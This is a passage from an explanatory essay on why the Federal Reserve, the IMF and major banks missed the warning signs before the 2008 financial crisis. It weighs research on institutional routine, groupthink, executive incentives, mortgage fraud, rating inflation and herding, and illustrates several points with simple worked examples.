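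The proposal thus ended in a private conversation, and the other governors never voted on it. Examinations might have exposed bad lending early, but they would not have covered independent companies such as New Century. Gramlich later estimated that such companies made about half of all subprime loans. The Fed could have reached them by writing rules, because in 1994 Congress had given it the power to ban unfair practices by any mortgage lender. The Fed did not adopt broad rules for subprime loans until July 2008.

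Gramlich was mainly trying to protect borrowers, and he also valued subprime lending because it had helped many poorer families buy homes. He warned about the quality of the loans but did not predict that their failure would cause a panic among banks.

### Counting words and remembering Long-Term Capital Management

Golub and colleagues used software to count terms in the transcripts of every FOMC meeting from 2003 to 2007. Words related to inflation usually appeared hundreds of times per meeting, and words related to growth almost as often. Subprime mortgages, CDOs and credit default swaps hardly came up until 2007. The Fed's economists and officials published more than a thousand documents a year, but in 2005 and 2006 only about five to seven a year touched on securitization, mortgage-backed securities or subprime loans.

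A few of those publications were useful. In 2004 Michael Gibson, an economist on the Washington staff, explained that CDOs were vulnerable to changes in correlation and to the business cycle. A 2005 Chicago Fed paper examined how derivatives could increase systemic risk. Some people at the Fed therefore understood parts of the problem, but their work had little effect on the committee's discussions.

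The committee had also recently seen a similar danger. In September 1998 the New York Fed arranged for a group of banks to rescue the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. At the FOMC meeting that followed, an official reported that the fund had pledged $125 billion of assets in repo deals and held positions worth another $1.45 trillion off its balance sheet. The list of banks that had failed to notice was "mind boggling", Greenspan said. Governor Laurence Meyer said reporters calling him had known more about the fund than he did, and urged his colleagues to study the episode.

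After one more conference call, the fund's name came up only twice in FOMC meetings from 1999 to 2006, both times in passing. Golub and colleagues found it in 12 of the 14,253 documents the Fed published between 1998 and 2008, and concluded that the Fed had largely forgotten the episode. But a search for the name would miss discussions of "1998" or "the Russian crisis". Officials may also have remembered the rescue as a success. The banks had paid for it, the economy had kept growing, and the Fed had shown that it could contain a crisis after it began.

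### Why the concerns did not last

Golub and colleagues tested four explanations for the Fed's lack of concern and attributed it to assumptions shared within the Fed: central banks should concentrate on inflation, firms' self-interest limits risk better than regulation does, and a central bank can repair the damage after a bubble bursts. They found no sign that the financial industry had corrupted officials, but admit that public documents would be unlikely to reveal it. They thought Greenspan's faith in free markets was too simple an explanation, because in May 2005 he had warned that the failure of a leading derivatives dealer could cause losses across the market.

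Unrealistic economic models played an indirect part. FOMC members seldom cited academic research, and from 1996 to 2007 they never mentioned the efficient markets hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all available information. But they relied on the staff's forecast, known as the Greenbook, which came partly from the Fed's main economic model. From 2005 to 2007, members expressed some agreement with the Greenbook in about 60 percent of their references to it, and disagreed with or criticized it in only 15 percent. In the January 2006 Greenbook, 3 of the 51 pages in the part containing the summary and forecast covered finance.

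Golub and colleagues particularly emphasize the role of routine. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, so a worrying remark often received no answer. In September 2005 Bies asked more questions about the market for mortgage securities, and in response Greenspan suggested a coffee break. Members also spent a lot of time wording their public statement. The regional banks, gathering news from local contacts, heard from manufacturers, shops and other ordinary businesses about seven times as often as from financial firms.

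Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, put more weight on how FOMC members understood the economy. They argue that members tended to interpret uncomfortable facts positively, and that relying mainly on macroeconomics to make sense of events made it hard for them to connect foreclosures, mortgage securities and the wider economy.

An earlier working paper from the same project, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tests this with topic models of transcripts from 2000 to 2008. A topic model is a statistical method that finds groups of words people tend to use together. It assumes that

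P(word | passage) = Σ (share of topic *k* in the passage) × P(word | topic *k*),

where the sum runs over all the topics. Suppose a speech is 70 percent about housing and 30 percent about growth. If "foreclosure" makes up 2 percent of the words in the housing topic and never appears in the growth topic, it should make up 1.4 percent of the words in the speech. The computer works backward from the words to estimate both the topics and their shares.

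The working paper found that macroeconomics dominated the committee's discussions throughout the period and that members discussed the different parts of the crisis separately. It also reported that they had little sense of a serious economic collapse even after Lehman failed. Any topic model sorts words into separate groups, so finding separate topics for housing and finance is evidence that members discussed them separately only if individual speeches rarely combined the two. The research team also read the transcripts closely to check its interpretation.

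In a December 2006 discussion, for example, Bies warned that private mortgage securities were much riskier than investors had realized. Other members described a two-track economy in which housing and car production were weak but everything else was growing. Ben Bernanke, who had succeeded Greenspan that year, compared the weak part, about 15 percent of the economy, with the other 85 percent. By this reasoning, a 10 percent drop in the weak part would directly reduce total output by only 1.5 percent. But the calculation included only the construction of houses and left out their role as collateral for loans and securities.

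The two research teams could both be right, although they seem to disagree about whether economic theory guided the FOMC. Golub and colleagues observe that members rarely cited theory and argued pragmatically from data. Fligstein and colleagues study the categories people use to sort data, which people have little reason to cite. A member could ignore academic papers and still think of housing mainly as a source of spending and jobs.

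The June 2005 meeting suggests that routine was not the main problem. For once, the committee set aside ample time for housing, and it heard conflicting presentations with senior bank supervisors present. It still concluded that the financial system could absorb the losses. Bies and Olson, the members who asked about mortgage securities, had both worked in banking, which supports the framing explanation. But routine may explain why nobody followed up on their questions. Housing came up again in September, but the committee did not discuss it at length again until December 2006.

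### What the transcripts cannot show

The Fed employed about 2,500 people to supervise banks, and they did most of their work outside the FOMC. From 1996 to 2007, senior supervision staff took part in only four of the FOMC's roughly one hundred meetings, and members mentioned the supervision division just eight times. The transcripts therefore show that supervisors' knowledge rarely reached the people who set interest rates, but they can't show how much the supervisors knew. Guynn's staff, for example, had a detailed account of how Florida's building boom would end. Researchers would need examination reports, most of which are confidential, to find out what supervisors knew about CDOs.

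FOMC members may also have held back in meetings because they had known since 1993 that the Fed would eventually publish the transcripts. Hansen, McMahon and Prat, who studied the effect on the committee, cite earlier research arguing that members became less willing to disagree with the chairman. An absence of worry in the transcripts is therefore weaker evidence of what members thought than the worries they did voice.

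### The IMF's account of its own failure

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews its members' economies and is supposed to warn them of dangers, a task it calls surveillance. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office, examines the years 2004 to 2007 using documents, interviews, focus groups and surveys. It concludes that the IMF gave few clear warnings and largely endorsed American and British financial policies. In April 2006 the IMF's main economic report described the world economy as enjoying an "extraordinary purple patch". When the IMF did worry about a crisis, it was usually about a collapse of the dollar.

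Some IMF staff had described something much closer to what happened. In 2006 a team of the IMF's financial experts wrote in a background paper for talks among major economies that foreign banks were heavily exposed to American mortgages through securities, that nobody knew where much of the risk had gone, and that hidden concentrations could cause contagion. Nobody followed up on their concerns. Rajan's speech at Jackson Hole did not influence the IMF's work program either, although he was its chief economist. Staff most often told the evaluators that this was because colleagues had thought his scenario improbable, but some blamed rivalry over who should lead the work on finance.

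The evaluators attributed the failure partly to groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group not to question its shared assumptions. Most of the IMF's economists had similar training and believed that markets would discipline banks and that rich countries were unlikely to have financial crises. A senior official later admitted that the large profits of American and British banks had been a missed warning sign. At the time, the IMF urged Germany and Canada to make their banks more profitable by encouraging innovation.

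The evaluators also said that departments rarely shared information. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* mentioned many of the risks that later materialized, but almost half of the economists surveyed in the departments that dealt with individual countries said they seldom or never used it. Other departments usually commented on draft reports too late to change them. The problem persisted after the crisis. *The Evaluation Framework*, by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, lists poor integration between departments among the problems the office's evaluations had found most often.

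Many staff members also censored themselves. They told the evaluators that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", and that they could not speak frankly to the governments that owned the institution. However, staff and managers reported no open pressure to change their conclusions about the United States, although the American authorities repeatedly refused a full IMF assessment of their financial system between 2004 and 2007.

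What the IMF told different countries is better evidence than what its staff remembered afterwards.

| Country | The IMF's view before the crisis |
|---|---|
| United States | Big banks were sound and systemic risk appeared low (2007) |
| United Kingdom | A fall in house prices might reduce consumption, but banks were strong |
| Ireland | An overheated property market endangered the banks, but the financial outlook was positive (2006) |
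| Switzerland | The two largest banks had high leverage and large foreign exposures (2007) |
| Iceland | Banks could withstand large shocks (2007), although they had grown to almost ten times GDP |

The same unit covered Britain and Ireland but raised risks in Ireland that it did not discuss in Britain. This suggests that its economists knew what to look for and deferred to the British authorities. Swiss officials welcomed advice on their banks and received more of it. But deference to powerful governments can't explain the report on Iceland, a country that a member of the IMF's own board compared to a hedge fund. For about six months afterwards, nobody led the IMF's work on Iceland.

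Some warnings were lost after the IMF delivered them. Its staff sometimes gave sensitive messages to officials privately and only orally, to avoid causing a panic. Some of those officials later admitted they couldn't remember what they had heard, because the written statement did not include it. Others complained that the IMF listed many risks in its reports without saying which were likely or urgent.

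The IMF's staff accepted the recommendations but disputed parts of the diagnosis. In its formal response, the IMF (2011) calls groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". The staff believed they had considered opposing views but had wrongly judged the evidence for them to be weaker. They added that financial experts from many backgrounds had also missed the crisis, and that most of the people who foresaw it were economists with doctorates from American and British universities. They also feared that a general instruction to emphasize risks would produce routine lists of dangers and more false alarms.

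The staff also complained that they had lacked data on banks' hidden exposures. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office did not consider this a main cause, partly because the IMF estimated financial losses at almost $1 trillion in April 2008 without any additional access to data. But by then markets had collapsed and banks had announced large losses, so the estimate does not show what economists could have worked out in 2006. The staff would have needed the banks' own records to identify which banks were in danger.

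### Citigroup and UBS

Banks did have those records. Richard Bowen, a senior underwriter at Citigroup, supervised checks on mortgages that the bank bought from other lenders and mostly resold. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that in mid-2006 he found that about 60 percent of one large group of these loans did not meet Citigroup's standards, often because documents were missing. In 2007 the share exceeded 80 percent. Citigroup had guaranteed the quality of the loans to their buyers, so it might have to buy them back. Bowen warned his managers repeatedly. On November 3, 2007, he emailed Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who chaired the board's executive committee, and three other senior executives.

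Bowen's case shows that a specific warning, backed by the bank's own data, could circulate for more than a year without stopping the purchases. But the most damage to Citigroup came from positions his warning did not cover, its investment bank's exposure of about $43 billion to the most senior tranches of CDOs built from subprime securities. Charles Prince, the chief executive, told the commission that he had not known about these positions until September 2007. He also said that it would not have helped him to hear earlier that they had a one-in-a-billion chance of going bad. If his staff judged the risk to be that small, earlier reports would have given him the same mistaken estimate.

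UBS was similarly divided. Its mortgage analysts, led by Laurie Goodman, published detailed research on subprime loans. Ashcraft and Schuermann later used the team's method to project losses. Meanwhile, UBS's traders accumulated about $50 billion of senior CDO tranches. The bank wrote down $18.7 billion on American mortgage positions in 2007.

In a report to shareholders in April 2008, UBS explained how its risk controls had missed the danger. Traders insured many of the senior tranches against the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. Past price data suggested that the tranches would never lose more than that, so the bank treated them as fully hedged and they added almost nothing to its VaR. The risk managers also relied on AAA ratings, and the bank was slow to add up the subprime exposure of its different units. Its analysts were pessimistic about the loans, but they could not easily correct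 a system that showed almost no risk in the tranches.

In a 2010 essay, *Silos and Silences*, the *Financial Times* journalist Gillian Tett argued that banks, regulators and newspapers had divided finance into separate specialties, so few people saw how they fitted together. She also said they treated complex credit as a dull technical subject best left to experts. Drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, she called this a "social silence", in which people avoid a subject because it seems boring, without anyone having to forbid it.

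Tett's account fits CDOs much better than house prices, which people discussed constantly. It also explains why someone like Bowen could report a problem within one specialty while hardly anyone in another knew about it. But almost every large organization, including the banks that did well, has separate departments and neglected subjects, so stories about Citigroup and UBS cannot show whether better organization would have helped.

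### Banks that did better

In March 2008 the Senior Supervisors Group, a committee of bank supervisors from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland, published a comparison of eleven large banks and securities firms, which it did not name. The firms that had avoided the worst losses tended to share information quickly across departments. Some had noticed trouble by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to reduce their exposure. The firms that avoided the worst losses also made their own estimates of what complex securities were worth, and several tested these estimates by selling a small share of their holdings. Firms with larger losses had more often relied on credit ratings, and on managers who passed information up the hierarchy without discussing it with other departments.

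Goldman Sachs is a well-known example of a bank that acted early. In December 2006, after its mortgage traders had lost money for ten days in a row, David Viniar, the chief financial officer, called a meeting with traders and risk managers. They could not fully explain the losses but decided to reduce the bank's exposure. They treated the repeated small losses as a reason to doubt their models, so they could act without predicting a housing crash.

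The supervisors' comparison is suggestive, but the supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged how well each firm was managed. A firm that cut its holdings on a lucky guess could look well organized afterwards. The report also covered losses only up to the end of 2007, nine months before Lehman failed.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli avoided part of this problem in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a 2013 study of large American bank holding companies. They built an index from facts that banks had published each year, so outsiders could have calculated it before the crisis. These facts included whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. They measured tail risk as the average return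 on a bank's shares during the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, or about twelve days.

Banks with a higher risk management index before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher index in one year also tended to have lower tail risk in the next. These results are better evidence that organization mattered than any account of a single bank, but they do not prove that powerful risk managers caused the difference. A cautious board might both appoint such a manager and avoid risky securities for other reasons. Ellul and Yerramilli used several statistical methods to address this possibility, but could not fully rule it out because banks did not appoint risk managers at random.

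The study also leaves out Lehman, Bear Stearns and AIG, which were at the center of the crisis, because they were not bank holding companies. And a risk manager's authority helps only if the manager recognizes the danger. At UBS, even a risk manager who could veto any trade would have had little reason to veto a AAA tranche that the bank's own measurements showed as almost riskless.

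## Whether insiders were mistaken or had reasons not to look

Even a powerful risk manager can do little at a bank whose staff would rather not know what could go wrong, and many people in the mortgage business earned more as long as the boom lasted. Foote and colleagues describe two rival explanations of why people in the business carried on. In the "bubble" story, which Foote and colleagues favor, bankers, lenders and investors expected house prices to keep rising, so the loans looked safe. In the "inside job" story, insiders knew the loans were bad, sold them to people who didn't, and kept the fees. Bhagat and Bolton (2011), in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, discuss a version of the second story in which executives' pay rewarded them for taking risks that would hurt long-term shareholders.

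### What each story predicts about insiders' own money

What insiders did at work can't settle the question. Let q be an insider's own estimate of the chance of a crash, b the extra pay from carrying on for another year, and s the amount a crash would cost this person. Carrying on pays if

b > qs, which means q < b/s.

Suppose an insider receives $1 million for carrying on, whether or not a crash follows, and loses $2 million if one does. At a 40 percent chance of a crash, the expected loss is $800,000, so the insider still gains on average by carrying on. An insider who thought a crash unlikely and one who saw the risk but cared only about the money would therefore behave the same way.

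Insiders earned no bonus for buying their own homes, so those purchases are better evidence of what they believed. Suppose a second home gains 20 percent of its price if the boom continues and loses 30 percent in a crash. If q is the probability of a crash, buying pays when 20(1 − q) > 30q, or when q is below 40 percent. Insiders who thought a crash likely would have sold or stopped buying, while sincere optimists would have bought at least as eagerly as other people with similar incomes.

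Borrowing complicates this because in some states a lender can take the house but not the borrower's other assets. A buyer there who puts 20 percent down can lose only that 20 percent, so the purchase is worthwhile at any q below 50 percent. A worried insider who still wanted a second home would have bought it in such a state, with as little money down as possible.

Someone could also buy a home while quite worried about a crash. A buyer who put the chance of a crash at 20 percent would still have gone ahead. That is four times the probability Lehman's analysts published, and far too high for a AAA security that a crash would ruin.

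### The homes that securitization managers bought

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked up the homes of 400 people who registered for the securitization industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, and many priced or traded mortgage securities. The study compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover home builders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law. The analysts are the more useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and their pay also rose during the boom.

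The first two rows of the table add up the yearly rates for 2004 to 2006. The last row compares each group's actual return with what its members would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000.

| | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes bought and moves to more expensive homes, per 100 homeowners | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners | 9 | 13 | 11 |
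| Return lost by trading, 2000–2010 | 3.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

The managers neither sold early nor held back from buying. The evidence that they were bolder buyers than other people is weaker. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the gap in purchases between managers and analysts was statistically significant in 2005, but the gap between managers and lawyers was not. The gap with analysts was widest in Southern California, where prices rose faster than in New York, although that comparison covers only 52 people.

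Managers who issued or sold mortgage securities, and so should have known the most about them, lost about 6 percentage points more by trading homes than managers who worked for investors did. People at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse than people at stronger firms.

Cheng and colleagues checked whether the managers had passed the risk to their lenders and found little sign of it. The typical loan stayed near 80 percent of the home's price throughout, and managers did not favor states that protect borrowers. They also did not buy cheaper homes relative to their incomes than the comparison groups did. In 2007 and 2008 the managers sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom. Those who had lost their jobs seem to account for much of the selling, which suggests they had expected their high pay to last.

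The study's data did not show whether managers had bet against housing in other ways, such as by shorting home builders' shares. The study also provides little evidence about subprime loans, because these managers weren't subprime borrowers. Lawsuits later turned up emails in which people who assembled CDOs called the underlying securities garbage. Bankers could think that of a particular deal and still buy a condominium because they believed housing prices in general would rise.

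An early draft of Cheng, Raina and Xiong's study (2012) reported that real estate lawyers had done better with their homes than the securitization managers had. If so, some people who knew property well were more cautious, but the published version does not include the comparison.

### What chief executives lost and what they had already taken

Chief executives had much more at stake in their banks than in their homes. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied the heads of 95 large American lenders and investment banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times that year's pay. Over the next two years, chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, with a median loss of $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no share sales, and a search of official filings found no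 hedges against a fall in the share price.

Banks did worse when their chief executives had more money at stake, the opposite of what we would expect if bad incentives had caused the losses. A stake larger by one standard deviation was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. Large cash bonuses and stock options did not predict poor results. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that these executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders, and turned out to be wrong.

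A bet that is good for a bank's shareholders can be bad for its lenders and for taxpayers. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $95 of debt, which leaves its shareholders with $5. It makes a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $12, so the bank loses $1 on average. The shareholders end up with $15 if the bet succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of $7.50. If it fails, the bank's lenders, or the taxpayers who rescue them, bear the remaining $7 of the loss. A chief executive with a large shareholding therefore has an incentive to make this bet even if he knows the odds.

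Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, object that counting only the final losses ignores the money executives had already taken home. They added up the cash that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman received from 2000 to 2008, in January 2009 dollars.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the five executives' holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |
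| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Chief executive's paper loss from the 2007 peak | over $900 million | $931 million |

The two teams took out about $1.4 billion and $1 billion, much more than their holdings had been worth in 2000. Neither firm reclaimed any bonuses when it collapsed. Someone who bought shares in 2000 and kept them lost most of the investment.

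Bebchuk and colleagues accept that executives who still owned so many shares in 2008 had not foreseen the collapse, but argue that regular cash payouts gave them a reason to raise short-term profits even if this increased the risk of disaster at some unknown date. Suppose a risky strategy earns an executive an extra $20 million in cash each year, but carries a 10 percent yearly chance of a crash that wipes out $100 million of the executive's shares. On average, the executive gains $10 million a year by continuing. After a crash, observers may see the $100 million loss and wrongly conclude that the executive could not have known about the risk.

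The timing of the sales helps show whether the sellers expected a crash or only knew there was a risk of one. Bear Stearns' team sold about $318 million of shares in 2003 but only $46 million in 2006, as the price neared its peak. People who expected a collapse would have sold more in 2006 than in 2003. Lehman's team sold about $170 million in both 2005 and 2006, roughly twice its usual amount. The team may have been worried, but Lehman's share price had also risen steeply, so selling the same number of shares brought in more money.

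### The case against an inside job

Foote and colleagues use evidence from the whole mortgage market to reject the "inside job" explanation of the crisis. Several of their twelve facts concern whether insiders tricked borrowers or investors.

Falling house prices explain mortgage defaults better than the popular account, in which borrowers were trapped when their low starting payments jumped. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84 percent had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan. The interest rate on the typical two-year adjustable loan from January 2005 rose from 7.5 to 11.4 percent in January 2007, but missed payments did not jump. Similar loans from January 2007 failed most often, although their rates did not rise after two years.

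Investors received plenty of information, including data from issuers on individual loans. Codes in the data showed whether the lender had checked a borrower's income, so investors who bought loans without that check knew it had not been done.

Foote and colleagues then look at who lost money and who made it. By June 2008, six of the ten firms with the largest subprime losses owned companies that made subprime loans. Executives at Bear Stearns had put their own money into the two hedge funds that collapsed in 2007. Some of the biggest winners were newcomers. John Paulson, who had never traded mortgages before, made $15 billion, and Michael Burry, a doctor turned fund manager, made almost $1 billion for his fund after reading public prospectuses.

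These losses also cast doubt on a popular remedy, the rule that lenders must keep 5 percent of the risk on certain loans they sell. Lenders made $791 billion of subprime loans in 2006 and 2007. Had they kept 5 percent of that, about $40 billion, a loss rate of 35 percent would have cost them $14 billion in total. Eight firms each lost more than that on mortgages anyway, so having money at stake had not made them careful.

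In theory, investors who can't judge the risk of a mortgage security act like the buyer of a used car with a broken odometer, who suspects the worst and offers very little. If investors had thought lenders were hiding something, they should have bought fewer mortgage securities, but they bought many more. Foote and colleagues infer that investors expected rising house prices to cover any losses, so borrowers' creditworthiness no longer seemed to matter.

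The evidence on who lost is weaker than it looks, because a banker who collected five years of bonuses from CDOs may have come out ahead even if the CDOs ruined the bank. Foote and colleagues come close to conceding this when they discuss the split between UBS's mortgage analysts and its traders. They suggest that employees who saw the danger may have lacked the right incentives to speak up, so the conflict may have been between "different floors of the same Wall Street firm". A comment on Equitable Growth adds that professional investors' mistakes don't excuse the regulators who let households bet several times their wealth on a market they could not understand.

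The used-car argument also assumes the buyer knows the odometer is broken, so it does not cover a seller who has turned the odometer back.

### False loan data and generous ratings

Many sellers misrepresented loans to investors. In a 2015 study, Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin checked what banks had told investors about loans against the borrowers' credit records. In 7 to 14 percent of loans, the banks had given false information about the borrower's stake in the house, for instance by leaving out a second mortgage. These loans defaulted about 70 percent more often than similar loans, yet investors had paid no less for pools that contained them. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Mortgage Fraud Fueled the Financial Crisis and Could Again* counts this study among those that found fraud at every stage of the mortgage supply chain.

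Griffin's *Ten Years of Evidence* (2021) reviewed this research and concluded that banks had knowingly misreported important features of the loans. He drew on more than 80 papers and on legal settlements between 11 banks and the Justice Department, according to UT Austin's *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020). The trade publication DS News reports that he found misreported information in 48 percent of loans securitized without government backing. This figure is much higher than the 2015 estimate, mainly because it includes inflated appraisals. Security prices suggest that buyers of AAA tranches did not know about the fraud. Investors may therefore have had as much data as Foote and colleagues say, but some of it was false.

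Griffin also concludes that rating agencies increasingly inflated their ratings to please the investment banks that paid them. Foote and colleagues had already argued that payment alone can't explain the failure, because banks paid for ratings of both mortgage securities and CDOs, but only the AAA ratings on CDOs failed on a large scale. This is a fair point, but an agency that wanted to please a customer had more room to inflate the ratings of CDOs, which depended on a correlation that nobody could observe.

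A better test is whether an agency followed its own model. If it was honestly mistaken, its ratings should match the model's results, and any adjustments should go in both directions. In a 2012 study of 916 CDOs, Griffin and Tang found that one leading agency had often made the AAA portion larger than its model allowed. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA portions under the model, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. An agency that was honestly relying on a bad model would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

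Fraud may also have helped to create the housing boom. In California zip codes where lenders misreported more than 15 percent of loans, prices fell by an average of 44.6 percent from 2007 to 2010, compared with 5.4 percent where the share was below 3 percent, the American Economic Association reports. The World Economic Forum's *The role of mortgage fraud in the financial crisis* (2015) describes research by Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, who suggest that the growing supply of credit, rather than already rising prices, drove lenders to overstate borrowers' incomes. A later study by Griffin, Sam Kruger and colleagues compared easy credit with speculation by property investors as causes of the boom, and found a strong link between excessive risky credit and the housing crisis, according to UT Austin's *Excessive Risky Credit Strongly Linked to Last Decade’s Housing Crisis, Study Says*.

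Bankers could know that the loans were worse than the documents claimed and still count on rising house prices to cover the losses, so none of this shows that they expected a crash. But the people responsible for the fraud had a good reason not to ask what would happen if prices fell.

Some insiders had changed their minds by 2007. That year Goldman Sachs arranged Abacus, in effect a bet on whether a set of BBB subprime securities would default. The hedge fund Paulson & Co. bet that they would, and two European banks took the other side. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused Goldman of failing to disclose that Paulson had helped choose the securities. The case fits the inside job story well, but it happened after house prices had started to fall.

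### Why managers might fail with the crowd

Managers may ignore their own judgment to protect their reputations, without being either sincere optimists or cheats. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published a model of this behavior, a form of herding that Rajan later warned about.

In a simplified version, half of all managers are able, but nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which ones. Able managers read the evidence the same way and are right 80 percent of the time. The others guess. Employers see whether two managers agreed and who was right, then work out how likely each is to be able.

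| Result for a manager | Chance that this manager is able |
|---|---|
| Right along with the other | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Wrong along with the other | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

Being wrong along with other managers does little harm to a manager's reputation, because able managers sometimes misread the same evidence together, but being wrong alone is very damaging. A manager who cares only about reputation should dissent only when at least 88 percent sure that the other manager is wrong. In the full model, managers copy one another even though employers realize they do it.

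The result depends on able managers making the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, a manager who was wrong would have a 29 percent chance of being able, whether or not the other was wrong too, so being wrong together would not protect either manager's reputation. Managers must also see what others are doing and care enough about their reputations to give up some profit.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz mention a related possibility, that chief executives feared losing their jobs if their banks grew more slowly than the market expected. In July 2007 Citigroup's Charles Prince told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for corporate takeovers, but the same reasoning applies to mortgages.

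A manager who follows the crowd against his or her own judgment should be more cautious in private than at work. The home purchases are evidence against this for most securitization managers, though a manager with only mild doubts might have bought a home anyway. Researchers could also compare people who depend on an employer's opinion with people who invest their own money, since only the first group gains by copying. If managers increased their mortgage holdings when rivals did, without new information about housing, that would also suggest copying.

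### Denial that spreads

People can also have motives for their sincere beliefs. In *Financial Crises*, a survey of research on many crises, Sufi and Taylor find convincing evidence that behavioral biases help explain why crises follow rapid growth in credit and high asset prices. In his 2013 paper "Groupthink", the economist Roland Bénabou modeled one such bias, in which people push bad news out of mind because it is painful.

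Consider an employee who will lose an amount L if every colleague keeps buying bad mortgages, and who can't avoid the loss by selling shares or leaving. Let k be the share of colleagues who are in denial, and s the weight the employee puts on the dread of a future loss. Facing the facts then costs skL in dread. Denial removes the dread but leads to bad private decisions, such as buying a second home, which cost m. In this simplified version of the model, the employee prefers denial if

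skL > m.

If L is $300,000, s is 0.2 and m is $40,000, the dread is equivalent to $60,000 when all the colleagues are in denial. This is more than m, so the employee joins them. When only half the colleagues are in denial, the dread is equivalent to $30,000, which is less than m, so the employee faces the facts. The same office could therefore settle into realism or denial, depending on how many people were in denial at the start.

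Denial spreads this way only if colleagues' mistakes hurt the employee and the employee cannot escape the damage. An employee who can sell everything and leave has nothing to dread. If colleagues' optimism helped the employee, for example because the colleagues worked harder on a project still worth finishing, bad news would be easier to bear and denial would not spread.

Home purchases can't show whether insiders were in denial or honestly mistaken, because people in denial believe what they tell themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own tests. The poor results of managers who sold mortgage securities, and of people at the weakest firms, fit Bénabou's model, since these people had the most to lose from facing the facts. But optimists may also have been more likely to take such jobs.

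The best evidence would come from how people handled information. Someone who is honestly mistaken gives good and bad news the weight it deserves, while someone in denial discounts or forgets bad news, and does so more as the stakes rise. JPMorgan's analysts saw signs of stabilization in one bad report after another, but sincere confidence in housing could also have led them to read the reports that way. An experiment could distinguish denial from honest error by showing everyone the same evidence, rewarding everyone for accurate forecasts, and giving some people an extra payment if prices rise. If those people predict rising prices more often than the others, their stake has distorted their beliefs.

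A banker told British officials that nobody had an incentive to run a severe stress test, which is a simpler reason not to look than denial. Someone who merely saw no gain in running the test might have read the results if someone else had provided them, while a person in denial would have ignored them.
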